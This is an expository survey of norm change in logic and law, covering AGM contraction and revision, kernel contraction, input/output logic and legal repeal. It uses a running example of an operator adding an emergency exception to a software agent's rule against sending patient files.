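# Revising rule bases when new exceptions surface: norm change in logic, law and AI agents

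## Rules, exceptions and ways of changing a rule base

Norm change is the study of how a set of written rules should change when someone adds a rule, repeals one or makes an exception to one. It began in legal theory as a logic of how repeal affects a legal code, and researchers now also apply it to the rules that govern software agents. Revising rules is difficult because they work in combination, so changing one alters what follows from the others. The need for a change also often becomes clear only when a case arises that the drafters did not foresee.

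Take a company that runs a software agent, a program that handles requests on its own within rules its operator has set. Its *rule base*, the finite set of rules explicitly written down, includes these two:

(1) A patient file counts as a client record.

(2) The agent must not send client records outside the company.

On 1 March an emergency ward asks for an unconscious patient's file, and the agent refuses. On 10 March the operator decides that the agent should grant such requests.

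Rule 2 is a *norm*, a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, and like most norms it has a condition: if something is a client record, the agent must not send it out. Rule 1 forbids nothing by itself. It is a *constitutive rule*, one that settles what counts as what, and without it rule 2 would not touch patient files at all. Together they yield a rule that nobody wrote:

(3) The agent must not send patient files outside the company.

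The ward's request is an *exception*, a kind of case that meets a rule's condition but where the rule's result should not hold.

Whether rule 3 is stated in the rule base or only follows from it can matter a good deal when the rule base changes. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) give a legal example in *Normative Change*, a survey of the field. Two versions of a criminal code set the age of consent at 14. In the first version, the limit only follows from a general definition that makes people legally competent at 14. The second contains the same definition and a separate rule that states the age. Both decide every case alike until the legislature raises the age of competence to 16. The age of consent then also rises to 16 in the first version. In the second, the separate rule still contains the age 14, and lawyers must work out whether the new definition applies to criminal law at all.

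The same problem can arise with the patient-file rules. If a careful drafter had written rule 3 into the rule base as a reminder, no decision before 10 March would have changed. But if an operator then added an emergency exception to rule 2, the agent would refuse the next ward too, because rule 3 would have no such exception.

In *The Exception Proves the Rule*, Holton takes up a claim by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that nobody can state the exceptions to a legal rule exhaustively. If Hart is right, the drafter could not have listed every exception at the start. Hart did not conclude that rules fail to bind. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, quotes him as saying that "A rule that ends with the word 'unless . . .' is still a rule". Another option would be to let the agent make the exception itself on 1 March. Frederick Schauer, whose position Finkelstein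 also sets out, argues that a rule open to new exceptions at the moment of application, in light of everything relevant, is no longer a rule, and that a decision-maker should depart from the wording only when the result would be absurd. Refusing a hospital the file of an unconscious patient may well be absurd enough. Still, a company that cannot predict what its agent will find absurd has a reason to keep the decision with the operator, even though that means a nine-day wait in this case.

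### Three ways to write the exception

The operator can narrow the prohibition, block it or outrank it. Narrowing, or *refinement*, replaces rule 2 by a weaker rule whose condition leaves the exception out:

(2*) The agent must not send client records outside the company, unless an emergency ward asks for the file of an unconscious patient.

Blocking leaves rule 2 as it stands and adds a rule about it:

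(4) When an emergency ward asks for the file of an unconscious patient, rule 2 does not apply.

Rule 4 permits nothing. It only keeps rule 2 from having its result, and logicians call such a rule a *defeater*. Outranking keeps rule 2 as well, but adds a permission and a *priority*, a statement that one rule prevails over another when the two disagree:

(5) When an emergency ward asks for the file of an unconscious patient, the agent may send it.

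(6) Rule 5 prevails over rule 2.

Under all three options, the agent sends the file in response to the ward's request. This assumes that the agent treats whatever no rule forbids as permitted. An agent that acts only on express permission would need rule 5, or something like it, alongside rule 2* or rule 4. Maranhão and colleagues work through the same options for a statutory ban with one exception, and trace each option to a different school of research. They remark that the resulting obligations and permissions may coincide while the underlying rules differ. Those differences affect the outcome when the rule base is next changed.

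| What the operator does next | After narrowing (1, 2*) | After blocking (1, 2, 4) | After outranking (1, 2, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the exception | Must restore a wording that the rule base no longer contains | Deletes rule 4, and rule 2 applies in full again | Deletes rules 5 and 6; deleting rule 6 alone leaves rules 2 and 5 in conflict |
| Replaces the prohibition by a new one that also covers summaries of client records | The exception disappears with rule 2*, and the agent refuses the next ward | Rule 4 refers to a rule that is gone, and the agent refuses the next ward | Rule 5 survives and conflicts with the new prohibition, with no priority between them |

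In two of the outcomes in the bottom row, nobody learns that the exception is gone until another ward calls. Outranking leaves a conflict, but a program that checks for conflicts can report it the same day. An operator could have worded rule 4 more broadly to block any prohibition on sending, but that would risk blocking later prohibitions that should apply even in emergencies.

The same choice arises in criminal codes. Finkelstein points out that a legislature can make the absence of self-defence part of the definition of murder, or put self-defence into a general provision that covers every relevant offence. Most criminal-law scholars who have considered the question treat it as largely one of style. Finkelstein disagrees, partly because the presumption of innocence loses most of its content if a legislature may draw the line between offence and defence wherever it likes. A related problem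 arises when an agent lacks facts. Suppose a caller claims to be an emergency ward and the agent cannot check. Rule 2*, read strictly, forbids sending only once the agent has established that this is *not* an emergency request, so it does not apply to an unverified call. Under rule 4 or rule 5, the prohibition stands until someone establishes the emergency.

*Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?* (Maranhão, 2006) reconstructs an opposing argument, in favour of narrowing, from the late papers of the Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. Suppose a code says that judges ought to punish murderers and ought not to punish minors. Although these norms clash only when a minor commits murder, Alchourrón held that a code which demands both punishment and no punishment in that case cannot guide anyone, and that only changing the norms' conditions resolves the conflict. Someone has to decide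 which change to make, because logic cannot settle it. Alchourrón distrusted logics in which a new fact cancels an old conclusion (the "snakes" of the title, after the symbol for such inference), because they hide the point at which someone changed the premises. This is also a practical problem for an operator who has to account for what the agent did. Rule 2* includes its exception in its own text, whereas a reader of rule 2 has to know that rule 4 exists.

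The operator could also leave the prohibition alone and change rule 1 so that an unconscious patient's file no longer counts as a client record. That would resolve the ward's request, but every other rule about client records, such as those on encryption, would also stop applying to those files. Courts have faced a similar problem in deciding whether police who hold only a search order may read the messages stored on a phone. Maranhão and colleagues report that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice classed such messages as written communication in 2014, so police needed an interception order, and as stored data in 2016, which a search order covers. In *Riley v. California* (2014), a similar case about searches during an arrest, the US Supreme Court instead added an exception, as in rule 2*, that removed the digital content of phones from the power to search.

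### What remains of a code after a repeal

The formal study of such changes grew out of a puzzle about repeal. Suppose a legislature repeals a rule that merely follows from other rules. This achieves nothing on its own, because the other rules still imply it, so the legislature must also repeal one of them, and it can often choose which. If rule 3 follows from rules 1 and 2 together, dropping either one will stop it from following, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over the other. Alchourrón and his colleague Eugenio Bulygin began working on the problem in the early 1970s.

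In *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial*, Carnota and Rodríguez recount that the logician David Makinson gave a lecture on the logic of norms while on holiday in Argentina in the late 1960s. Alchourrón was in the audience, and soon after they met he asked Makinson how to choose between the possible outcomes of repealing a norm. Makinson first replied that "the plurality is just an unfortunate fact of life" and that logic could not decide between them. He did not have to retract this, but the two men came to think that logic could describe the whole set of possible outcomes and state principles that every repeal ought to satisfy.

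Alchourrón and Makinson made their first attempt in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981). It considers a judge or official who must reach a verdict from a code after a repeal that has several possible results. The method collects the *remainders*, the largest parts of the code from which the repealed norm no longer follows. For a code of rules 1 and 2, with rule 3 as the norm to repeal, the remainders are rule 1 alone and rule 2 alone. The paper then assumes a ranking among the norms, a natural enough assumption in law, and works out when the ranking selects a single remainder. Neither remainder would suit the operator in the patient-file case, because keeping only rule 1 lets every client record leave the company, and keeping only rule 2 removes protection from all patient files. Deleting whole rules is too coarse a way to add an exception, which is one reason later work turned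 to refinement.

A new permission can raise the same puzzle as a repeal. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) gives the example of a father who has ruled that his children may watch TV only if they eat dinner, and may eat dinner only if they do their homework. He then lets them watch TV today without doing their homework. This contradicts a rule he never stated but which follows from the other two, that the children may watch TV only if they do their homework. At least one of the stated rules must therefore be set aside, if only for the day.

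While the 1981 paper was in press, Alchourrón and Makinson realised that their method worked for any set of sentences, including a person's beliefs or the contents of a database. They published the general theory with the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in 1985, and it became known as AGM after their initials. In this theory, *contraction* changes a set so that a chosen sentence no longer follows from it, and *revision* adds a sentence and gives up whatever is needed to stay consistent. When applied to norms, these operations are called *derogation* and *amendment*. Carnota and Rodríguez note that the 1981 paper closed with possible uses outside law, including an information system that has accidentally taken in contradictory data and has to keep running safely while people repair the cause.

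### Five tests for a change

Whether the change of 10 March succeeded depends on five things. The exception must take effect, so that the agent really does send the file when the next ward asks, whatever reminders lie elsewhere in the rule base. Little else should change: the operator meant to release the files of unconscious patients to emergency wards and nothing more. No contradiction may appear, either at once or when some later set of facts brings two rules into play together. Old correct decisions must survive. If the agent rightly refused an insurer in February that had marked its request "urgent", an exception worded for "urgent requests" would reverse that refusal, which is a *regression*. And the delay between the first bad refusal and the working exception should be short, because the agent goes on deciding cases in the meantime. (What becomes of the refusal of 1 March itself is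 a separate matter, for which lawyers distinguish *abrogation*, a repeal for the future only, from *annulment*, which also undoes past effects.)

Theorists have studied the first three tests for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists success, minimal loss and consistency among the requirements that the AGM theory places on its operations. "Little else" is hard to measure because one can count either altered rules or altered behaviour. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) observes that when a revision relaxes some norms and tightens others, the old and new sets can be compared only by the behaviours they allow. Regression is narrower and easier to check, because an operator can rerun past cases. The classical theory does not address delay. Its models take a set of sentences and an input and return a new set, and the encyclopedia notes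 that they contain no explicit representation of time.

The available evidence covers these tests unevenly. A theorem can establish, for all rule bases that fit its assumptions, that every change of a certain form takes effect without contradiction, or that no change can meet some combination of demands. A complexity result shows how computing time grows with the size of the rule base, usually in the worst case, and so covers the machine's part of the delay. A simulation can follow agents that keep acting while their rules change and count the bad decisions they make during the change, but in a world that its designers invented. A benchmark measures how often a program or a language model gets prepared cases right after a change, including cases it got right before. A field record, such as the change log of a rule system in use, can show how long operators took and which changes they had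 to reverse, but seldom what another method would have done in the same place.

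## Theorems on removing a rule that follows from other rules

The AGM theory describes changes to sets of sentences that contain everything they imply. It treats rules as ordinary sentences, such as "if something is a patient file, it is a client record". Logicians write Cn(A) for all the logical consequences of a set A, and call a set K *logically closed* when K = Cn(K). A closed code that contains rules 1 and 2 of the patient-file example therefore also contains rule 3, along with infinitely many other sentences that no drafter would write.

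To contraction, written K ÷ p, and revision, written K ∗ p, the theory adds *expansion*, which puts a sentence p into K and removes nothing, so that K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), even where this produces a contradiction. Only expansion has a single fixed result. For contraction, the theory instead lays down conditions that any reasonable operation should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the six basic ones:

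| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The new code contains everything it implies |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(K ÷ p) | p no longer follows, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | A repeal adds nothing |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ Cn(K), then K ÷ p = K | Repealing what the code never implied changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Two wordings of the same norm give the same repeal |
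| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting p back restores the whole old code |

Recovery is there to prevent needless losses. It requires a repeal to leave so much in place that re-enacting p would undo it completely.

### From maximal subsets to a contraction

The construction that meets these conditions, *partial meet contraction*, starts from the remainders, the maximal subsets of K that do not imply p. The set of all remainders is K ⊥ p. A *selection function* γ selects one or more remainders, and the result is the intersection of those selected, so K ÷ p = ⋂γ(K ⊥ p). If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K does not change.

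If K is the closed code of rules 1 and 2, in a language with terms only for patient files, client records and the ban on sending, then K has exactly two remainders for rule 3. One contains rule 1 and a narrower ban on sending client records other than patient files. The other contains rule 2 and a strange conditional: if the agent must not send a patient file, then that file counts as a client record. An operator who selects both remainders keeps only the narrower ban and the strange conditional.

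These remainders contain more than those of the written code, which were rule 1 alone and rule 2 alone. This can help the operator. Suppose the operator contracts only by the ban on sending an unconscious patient's file to an emergency ward, instead of by rule 3. One of the two remainders then consists of rule 1, rule 2* and their consequences, so the selection can produce the refinement the operator wanted.

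According to the theory's central theorem, an operation on a closed set satisfies the six postulates if and only if some selection function generates it in this way. Accepting the postulates therefore means accepting partial meet contraction, but the postulates don't determine which remainders to select. Sensible changes lie somewhere between selecting a single remainder and selecting all of them. If the function always picks a single remainder, the contraction leaves open only one way for p to be false. Once the negation of p is added, the code settles every question the language can express, including questions no legislator considered. If the function always picks all the remainders, contracting and then adding the negation of p leaves only that new sentence and its consequences.

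Revision needs no construction of its own. The *Levi identity*, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds it out of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The legislature first removes whatever conflicts with p and then adds p. A revision built this way always contains p, and it is consistent unless p contradicts itself. The *Harper identity*, K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p), defines contraction from revision. To repeal p, the legislature keeps only what the current code shares with the code as it would be if revised to include ¬p. Makinson proved that the two identities match, so building a revision from a contraction that satisfies the postulates, and then a contraction from that revision, gives back the original contraction.

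Maranhão and colleagues apply these ideas to an invented amendment. A regulation states that Brasília is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be in the capital. The legislature now enacts that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. This contradicts neither rule by itself, only their joint consequence that the administration must be in Brasília. By the Levi identity that consequence has to go first, and the two written rules allow three ways of removing it:

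- Keep Brasília as the capital and drop the rule that the administration must be in the capital. This is plausible, but a budget for the capital that includes the upkeep of federal offices would then make little sense.
- Keep the administration tied to the capital and drop the statement that Brasília is the capital. Any later law that names a capital other than Rio would then cause a new contradiction.
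- Drop both, which leaves Brazil without a defined capital and every other rule that mentions the capital in doubt.

These correspond to selecting one remainder, the other, or both. All three are proper revisions, and Maranhão and colleagues conclude that a logical analysis should show this indeterminacy.

### Kernels in a finite rule base

Operators edit a finite file of rules, not an infinite closed set, and Sven Ove Hansson developed *kernel contraction* for this case. A kernel for p is a minimal set of written rules that implies p, so removing any one rule from it leaves a set that no longer implies p. An *incision function* picks at least one rule from every kernel, and the contraction deletes exactly those rules.

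In the patient-file base, rules 1 and 2 imply rule 3 only together, so the only kernel for rule 3 is {1, 2}. The incision function can pick rule 1, rule 2 or both, which leaves {2}, {1} or an empty base. If the base also contains rule 3 as a reminder, {3} is a second kernel, and the function has to pick rule 3 and at least one of the other two. An operator who computes the kernels will therefore always find the reminder.

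When kernels overlap, removing a norm from one can also remove it from another. Alchourrón and Bulygin point out in *The Expressive Conception of Norms* (1981) that if each of the pairs {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z} implies the unwanted norm, it is impossible to remove exactly one norm from every pair. Breaking all three pairs requires removing at least two norms, and any two of them form one of the pairs.

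Hansson proved that every partial meet contraction is a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions. Those are more wasteful. Suppose a second definition in the base also makes patient files client records. Deleting rule 2 alone would then break both kernels. A kernel contraction may delete rule 1 as well and keep the second definition, a result that no partial meet contraction gives.

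Even so, kernel contraction limits which rules can be removed. It satisfies *core-retainment*, which allows a rule to be removed only if some part of the base fails to imply p without that rule but implies p with it. A rule that client records must be encrypted contributes nothing to any derivation of rule 3, so kernel contraction keeps it, regardless of the size of the rule base or the incision function used.

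### Choosing which rule to give up

The incision function, like the selection function, represents a decision that somebody has already made. Alchourrón and Makinson showed in 1981 that such a decision is necessary only when some norms in a code jointly imply the unwanted norm and none of them implies it alone. Otherwise, deleting every norm that implies it alone gives a unique result.

Alchourrón and Makinson make that choice with a *hierarchy of regulations*, a code together with a partial ordering of its norms. The ordering may be based on cross-references in the text, the powers of the bodies that issued the norms, their dates, or how specific they are. It is partial because many pairs of norms have no clear ranking. To compare remainders, they extend the ordering from norms to sets, assuming that a set is no more secure than its most exposed member. A non-empty set C is strictly more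 exposed than a set B if, for every norm in B, C contains some norm that ranks below it. They did not think any such definition was correct a priori, and arrived at theirs after considerable experimentation.

Suppose that the company's board adopted rule 2, while a records clerk wrote rule 1 into a glossary. Then {1} is more exposed than {2}, the ranking selects {2}, and the glossary entry is removed. The result is unique, but it is hardly what the operator wanted, because the rules no longer protect patient files from anyone. A ranking by authority removes the rule with less authority, which may not be the rule whose loss does less harm.

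Gärdenfors proposed ranking sentences by their value instead. In his relation of *epistemic entrenchment*, laws of nature rank above single facts, for example, because laws explain more. Contraction gives up the least entrenched sentences first. The ordering is transitive, a sentence never ranks above its own consequences, and a conjunction ranks at least as high as one of its parts. If K is consistent, the sentences outside it rank lowest. Only logical truths rank highest. When p is not a logical truth, a sentence q in K survives contraction by p exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. The resulting operations are exactly the partial meet contractions that select remainders by a transitive preference. They also satisfy two supplementary postulates about conjunctions: any sentence that survives removing p alone and also survives removing q alone survives removing "p and q"; and if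 removing "p and q" also removes p, every sentence that survives that removal also survives removing p alone.

This theorem is elegant but would be hard for the company to apply. To find out whether rule 1 stays when rule 3 is removed, someone must know whether the sentence "rule 1 or rule 3" ranks above rule 3. People can rank rules by source or importance, but few have opinions about how to rank a disjunction of two rules.

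Lawyers have their own criteria, which Maranhão and colleagues set out. *Lex superior* prefers the rule from the higher source, *lex posterior* the later rule, and *lex specialis* the rule for the more specific circumstances. *Lex superior* clearly takes precedence over the other two, but there is no settled order between *lex posterior* and *lex specialis*. In their example, an older rule entitles electricity distributors to use road margins for their transmission networks, and a newer statute lets a private company that runs a federal road exploit the road's margins commercially. The two conflict if "use" means use free of charge and commercial exploitation includes charging the distributor a fee. *Lex posterior* favours the road company. *Lex specialis* seems to favour the distributor, because the older rule concerns one kind of user while the newer one covers them all. But the newer rule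 could also be called more specific, since it concerns only roads under concession, and then *lex specialis* would favour the road company too.

Another difficulty, which stronger criteria would not solve, is that the legal criteria compare a new norm with an old one, while the choice in a kernel is often between two old norms of equal standing. Suppose a constitution newly forbids discrimination between national and foreign capital in any free economic activity. One existing rule classes all industries as free economic activities except those on a list of public services, and aviation is not on the list. Another requires national investors to control airlines. *Lex superior* makes the constitutional rule prevail over what these two rules imply together, but it does not determine whether the legislature should reclassify aviation or open airlines to foreign control. Likewise, *lex posterior*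 does not settle the choice between the two older rules in the Brasília case.

### Objections to recovery and to logical closure

Recovery has drawn more criticism than any other postulate, though it fits some cases well. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, describe someone who feels for a latchkey in the usual pocket, does not find it, stops believing that it is there, then finds it half a second later and regains the old beliefs. Recovery is harder to defend in the case of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son, and so also believes that she had a child. The reader finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe that she had a son, although the source did not report one, because the contraction kept the sentence "if she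 had a child, she had a son". The problem is even clearer in arithmetic. Someone who believed that a number was divisible by 6, gave up the belief that it was divisible by 2, and then learned that it was divisible by 8 must now believe that it is divisible by 24.

Both kinds of case arise in the closed patient-file code. If the operator selected the remainder with rule 1, later re-enacting rule 3 brings back the general ban of rule 2, which seems reasonable. If the operator selected the remainder with rule 2, re-enacting rule 3 brings back rule 1 through the strange conditional. Patient files then become client records again, and every duty about encrypting client records applies to them, although the operator re-enacted only a ban on sending. In the finite base, re-enacting rule 3 changes {2} to {2, 3}, and rule 1 stays deleted.

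Makinson replied that the counterexamples rely on a thought such as "I believe this only because of that", which a plain set of sentences does not record. He found recovery acceptable for a "naked" theory, one without such reasons. Hansson answered that actual beliefs always come with reasons, so there are no naked cases to have intuitions about, for or against recovery. Glaister (2000) argued in *Recovery Recovered* that the conflicts disappear once one identifies exactly which beliefs a person is giving up. The reader who discards the novel gives up "Cleopatra had a child" and also "she had a son or she had no daughter", which is logically equivalent to the conditional that caused the trouble.

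Attempts to find a milder substitute for recovery have not gone well for closed sets. Core-retainment looks much weaker than recovery, yet any operation on a closed set that satisfies it also satisfies recovery. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* treats this as a reason to trust recovery after all, since it is hard to state in any other way that beliefs which play no part in implying p should stay. *Severe withdrawal* does not satisfy recovery, but it has another defect. For any two believed sentences that are not logical truths, giving up the first removes the second, giving up the second removes the first, or both. For example, a scholar who came to doubt where her car is would also have to doubt who wrote *The Tempest*, or one who came to doubt who wrote *The Tempest* would also have to doubt where her car is.

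Hansson's argument seems stronger for rule bases. A written code is never naked, because its text separates what was enacted from what merely follows. In some logics of conditional norms, recovery is incompatible with the other postulates. The dispute matters less for amendments than for bare repeals. Dropping recovery leaves the same class of revisions under the Levi identity, because the conditionals that recovery protects follow anyway once the new sentence is added.

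There are several related objections to logical closure. In a closed set, someone who believes that the keys are in her pocket also believes that the keys are in her pocket or the Archbishop of York is a Quranist Muslim. Fermé and Hansson object that she holds the second belief only because of the first, so it should disappear with the first without any mechanism to select it for removal. Closed sets are also infinite in any realistic language, so a contraction has to choose among infinitely many infinite remainders. Finally, the only inconsistent closed set is the one that contains every sentence, so an operator who discovers a contradiction in a closed code can't pick out the original rules to repair them, whereas in a finite base the contradictory rules can still be inspected and removed.

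Levi defended closed sets by saying that they represent what someone is *committed* to believing, rather than what they actually think. This suits law fairly well, since courts hold people to what a statute implies. But legal theorists disagree about whether implied rules belong to the legal system. Maranhão and colleagues report that some theorists count them as part of it, that Andrei Marmor accepts their binding force without counting them as part of it, and that Joseph Raz counts them only if the authority endorses the derivation.

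### Equal consequences, different amendments

That disagreement has practical effects once the code changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a minimal example of two bases, {p, q} and {p, p ↔ q}, with the same consequences. Let p be "client records must stay in the company" and q "supplier records must stay in the company". One drafter writes out both rules. Another writes the rule for client records and adds that supplier records must stay if and only if client records must. The two codes require the same things until the company decides that client records need no longer stay. Supplier records must then still stay under the first code, but may leave under the second.

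The two codes diverge because their kernels for q differ. In the first, {q} is itself a kernel, and the amendment leaves it intact. In the second, the only kernel for q is {p, p ↔ q}, which the amendment breaks. Codes with the same consequences can have different kernels because kernels depend on the written text. The same holds for the criminal codes with and without an explicit age of consent, and for the patient-file base with and without its reminder. In 2009, after a controversial Supreme Court ruling, Brazil's legislature made this kind of change by adding to its criminal code an age limit that already followed from two other provisions. The new text arguably altered no obligation, but it did alter the effect that later amendments would have.

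The classical theory can reproduce such differences only by giving the two drafters different selection functions for the same closed set. The information about what each drafter wrote is then in the selection function rather than in the code.

### The ranking that the theorems presuppose

An operator who removes a rule from every kernel for rule 3 can be certain that rule 3 no longer follows from the remaining rules, and that the rules that played no part in deriving it are intact. Testing on sample cases could not establish this. The guarantee of consistency is weaker than it looks, though. Read as ordinary sentences, "the agent must not send patient files" and "in an emergency the agent may send anything" are consistent. Together they imply that no emergency involves a patient file, so the contradiction appears only when one does.

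Success can also be too strong, because an AGM operation removes or accepts almost anything on request. Fermé and Hansson quote critics who call such a system "totally trusting" of its latest input. Makinson's *screened revision* protects a core of sentences and rejects any input that contradicts them. A company could put its statutory duties in such a core, but it would have to decide for itself what belongs there.

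The ranking of the remaining rules has to come from people as well. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of how to implement belief change, Almeida and Casals (2026) observe that the theory requires preference orderings but offers limited guidance on how to acquire them from users, data or experts. Even a good ranking covers only one change in the original 1985 model, because contraction produces a new set but no new selection function for the next change. An operator who gives up rule 1 in March must choose again at the next repeal, and no postulate requires the two choices to follow the same policy. Later theories of repeated revision add a new selection function after each change, and Hansson considers kernel contraction better suited to such sequences than partial meet contraction.

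## Theorems on changing conditional norms

The AGM theorems treat a rule as a sentence, and logicians usually say that a conclusion follows from a set of sentences if it must be true whenever they are. Norms fit this definition badly. *Norm-system revision* (Stolpe, 2010) gives the example of a Norwegian regulation that closes all shops on Sundays except those that deal mainly in groceries and have less than 100 square metres of sales area. The authorities laid down this rule for political reasons, and choosing 120 square metres would not have been an error of fact. If a norm is neither true nor false, it is unclear what it means for one norm to follow from others. Dubislav and Jørgensen each raised this problem in 1937.

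The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen tried to apply logic to norms through statements about them. For example, "Norwegian law requires most shops to close on Sundays" is true, and ordinary logic applies to it. Stolpe objects that this approach is either trivial or circular. If a legal system contains only enacted norms, such statements merely list them. If it also contains implied norms, we must already know which norms imply which to tell whether a statement about them is true.

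*Input/output logic*, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair (a, x) rather than a sentence. Here a is the condition and x is the result, and only an authority's decree connects them. The pair has no truth value, but a and x are ordinary sentences, so classical logic still applies to each separately.

Representing norms as pairs also avoids an odd AGM result, in which a ban on sending patient files and a permission to send anything in an emergency together imply that no emergency involves patient files. As pairs, the two norms conflict only when such an emergency occurs.

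### From facts to duties

In the patient-file example, let a stand for "someone outside asks for a client record" and x for "the agent does not send it". Rule 2 is then the pair (a, x). The simplest way to derive duties from a set of rules R is *simple-minded output*:

out₁(R, a) = Cn(R(Cn(a)))

Reading from the inside out, one first takes everything the facts a imply, then collects the results of all rules whose conditions are among these consequences, and finally adds everything those results imply. A set of rules implies a further rule (a, x) if x is in the output for a. The facts themselves do not pass into the output, so the fact that the agent has sent a file does not mean that it ought to have sent it.

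Simple-minded output allows three kinds of inference from rule to rule. One may make a condition more specific, weaken a result, or join two results that have the same condition. The first of these is what makes exceptions difficult. If b stands for "an emergency ward is asking and the patient is unconscious", rule 2 implies (a ∧ b, x), which forbids sending the record in an emergency too. Removing that consequence means changing rule 2. (Other logics keep rule 2 and block the inference, for instance with a defeater.)

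*Basic output*, out₂, adds reasoning by cases. It consists of whatever simple-minded output yields under every complete description of the situation in which a is true. Suppose one rule requires an agent to log a request if it is an emergency, and another requires the agent to log it if it is not. If the agent does not know whether the request is an emergency, it has no duty to log it under simple-minded output, because neither condition is established, but it must log it under basic output.

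*Reusable output*, out₃, adds chaining instead, by feeding results back in as if they were facts. If the agent must log every release, and must encrypt the log of any release it has logged, then under reusable output it must encrypt the log as soon as it releases a file. Logicians dispute whether duties should chain like this, since an agent that has wrongly failed to log a release has no log to encrypt.

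### Recovery fails without reasoning by cases

In *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (2016), Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre rewrote the AGM postulates for pairs. A set of rules closed under one of these output operations replaces the closed set K, and a rule (a, x) replaces the sentence p. Closure, inclusion, vacuity, success and recovery otherwise keep their meaning. All five can hold together for basic output, but not for simple-minded or reusable output.

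An exception that someone adds and then withdraws shows why:

1. The company starts with the closed code of rule 2, (a, x).
2. It removes the emergency case, (a ∧ b, x). The general rule (a, x) must go too, because it implies the rule just removed. The ban on all other requests, (a ∧ ¬b, x), can stay.
3. The company changes its mind and puts (a ∧ b, x) back.

Recovery requires the general ban (a, x) to be restored at this point. The code now forbids sending the record both in an emergency and when there is no emergency. Basic output allows reasoning by cases, and because the ban holds in both cases, (a, x) is restored. Simple-minded output does not restore it, because an agent that knows only a does not know whether there is an emergency.

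Keeping more rules in step 2 would not help. The rule the company puts back applies only when b is known, so the general ban could return only if the remaining rules already implied it. In that case, step 2 would not have removed anything. Reusable output fails for the same reason. When the duty not to send the file is reused as a fact, the agent still cannot infer from it whether this is an emergency.

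For the company, the difference matters when a caller claims to be an emergency ward and the agent cannot verify this. Before the company added the exception, the agent would have refused to send the file. After the company adds the exception and withdraws it again, an agent with simple-minded output has no rule for this caller, although the operator believes that the old ban is back. Basic output, which reasons by cases, does forbid sending the file after the withdrawal. While the exception is in force, however, it does not forbid sending the file to an unverified caller, because one of the two cases contains no ban.

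Under basic output, (a ∧ b, x) and (a ∧ ¬b, x) together imply (a, x), so removing the general ban (a, x) means giving up at least one of its two halves. Selecting a single remainder keeps exactly one half, while intersecting several remainders can lose both. Under simple-minded output, the company can drop the general ban and keep both halves.

Amendments are easier to formalize than repeals. The revision postulates are consistent even for simple-minded and reusable output, and the Levi identity produces a suitable revision from any rule contraction that satisfies the postulates other than recovery. It is also easier to handle finite rule bases than closed codes. Boella and colleagues show that two of Hansson's representation theorems still hold when pairs replace sentences, so an operator can compute the kernels of an unwanted rule and delete at least one rule from each, much as it would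 for sentences. They describe transferring the theory for closed sets as "much more problematic".

### Derogation that stays local

Stolpe accepts that recovery fails for simple-minded output and works out what holds in its place. The construction is still partial meet contraction, now on a closed set of pairs, but two new conditions replace recovery:

- *Input dependence*: if removing (a, x) also removes some norm (c, y), then a implies c.
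- *Local recovery*: if a implies c, any norm (c, y) of the old code returns once (c, x) is added.

Together with closure, inclusion, success and extensionality, these postulates characterise exactly the derogations the construction produces. In the withdrawn exception, local recovery means the company must re-enact the ban under its old general condition a; re-enacting only the emergency half is not enough. Stolpe also proves that derogation at the condition of the removed norm is AGM contraction applied to the duties in force there.

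According to Stolpe, this locality arises because norms are arbitrary stipulations, each tied to its own condition. But input dependence is awkward for exceptions because it protects every norm whose condition is more specific than that of the norm removed. Rule 2 implies a ban on sending the record in an emergency on a Tuesday. Derogating from the general emergency ban leaves this more specific ban in place, along with one for every other day of the week. The agent would therefore send the record if it knew only that there was an emergency, but refuse once it learned what day it was.

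Amendment inherits this defect, because Stolpe defines it with the Levi identity, here written for pairs:

out(G) ∗ (a, x) = out((out(G) ÷ (a, ¬x)) ∪ {(a, x)})

The theorem guarantees that no contradiction arises at the condition a, unless x contradicts itself, but contradictions can still arise under more specific conditions. For example, if the company adds a duty to send the file in emergencies, the surviving ban for Tuesdays conflicts with that duty when an emergency falls on a Tuesday.

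Stolpe argues against demanding consistency everywhere. Someone may volunteer for both the fire brigade and a Red Cross rescue unit, and then a fire and an avalanche happen at the same time in different places. Making both commitments was not irrational, and a good model should predict the conflict rather than forbid the combination. This argument is convincing for two commitments that happen to conflict, but less so for an exception that stops working because of an irrelevant fact.

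Boella and colleagues found that, for simple-minded and reusable output, the Harper identity no longer recovers the original contraction from the revision. Under Stolpe's conditions it does so for simple-minded output, and derogation and amendment again determine each other.

### Permissions as derogations

Stolpe developed these operators mainly to explain permission. An act may be permitted because nothing forbids it or because the code explicitly permits it. The second kind of permission often takes the form of an exception. The Norwegian personal data act, in the version Stolpe quotes, bans processing personal information except in listed cases, including when it is necessary to protect the person's vital interests, which would cover the unconscious patient.

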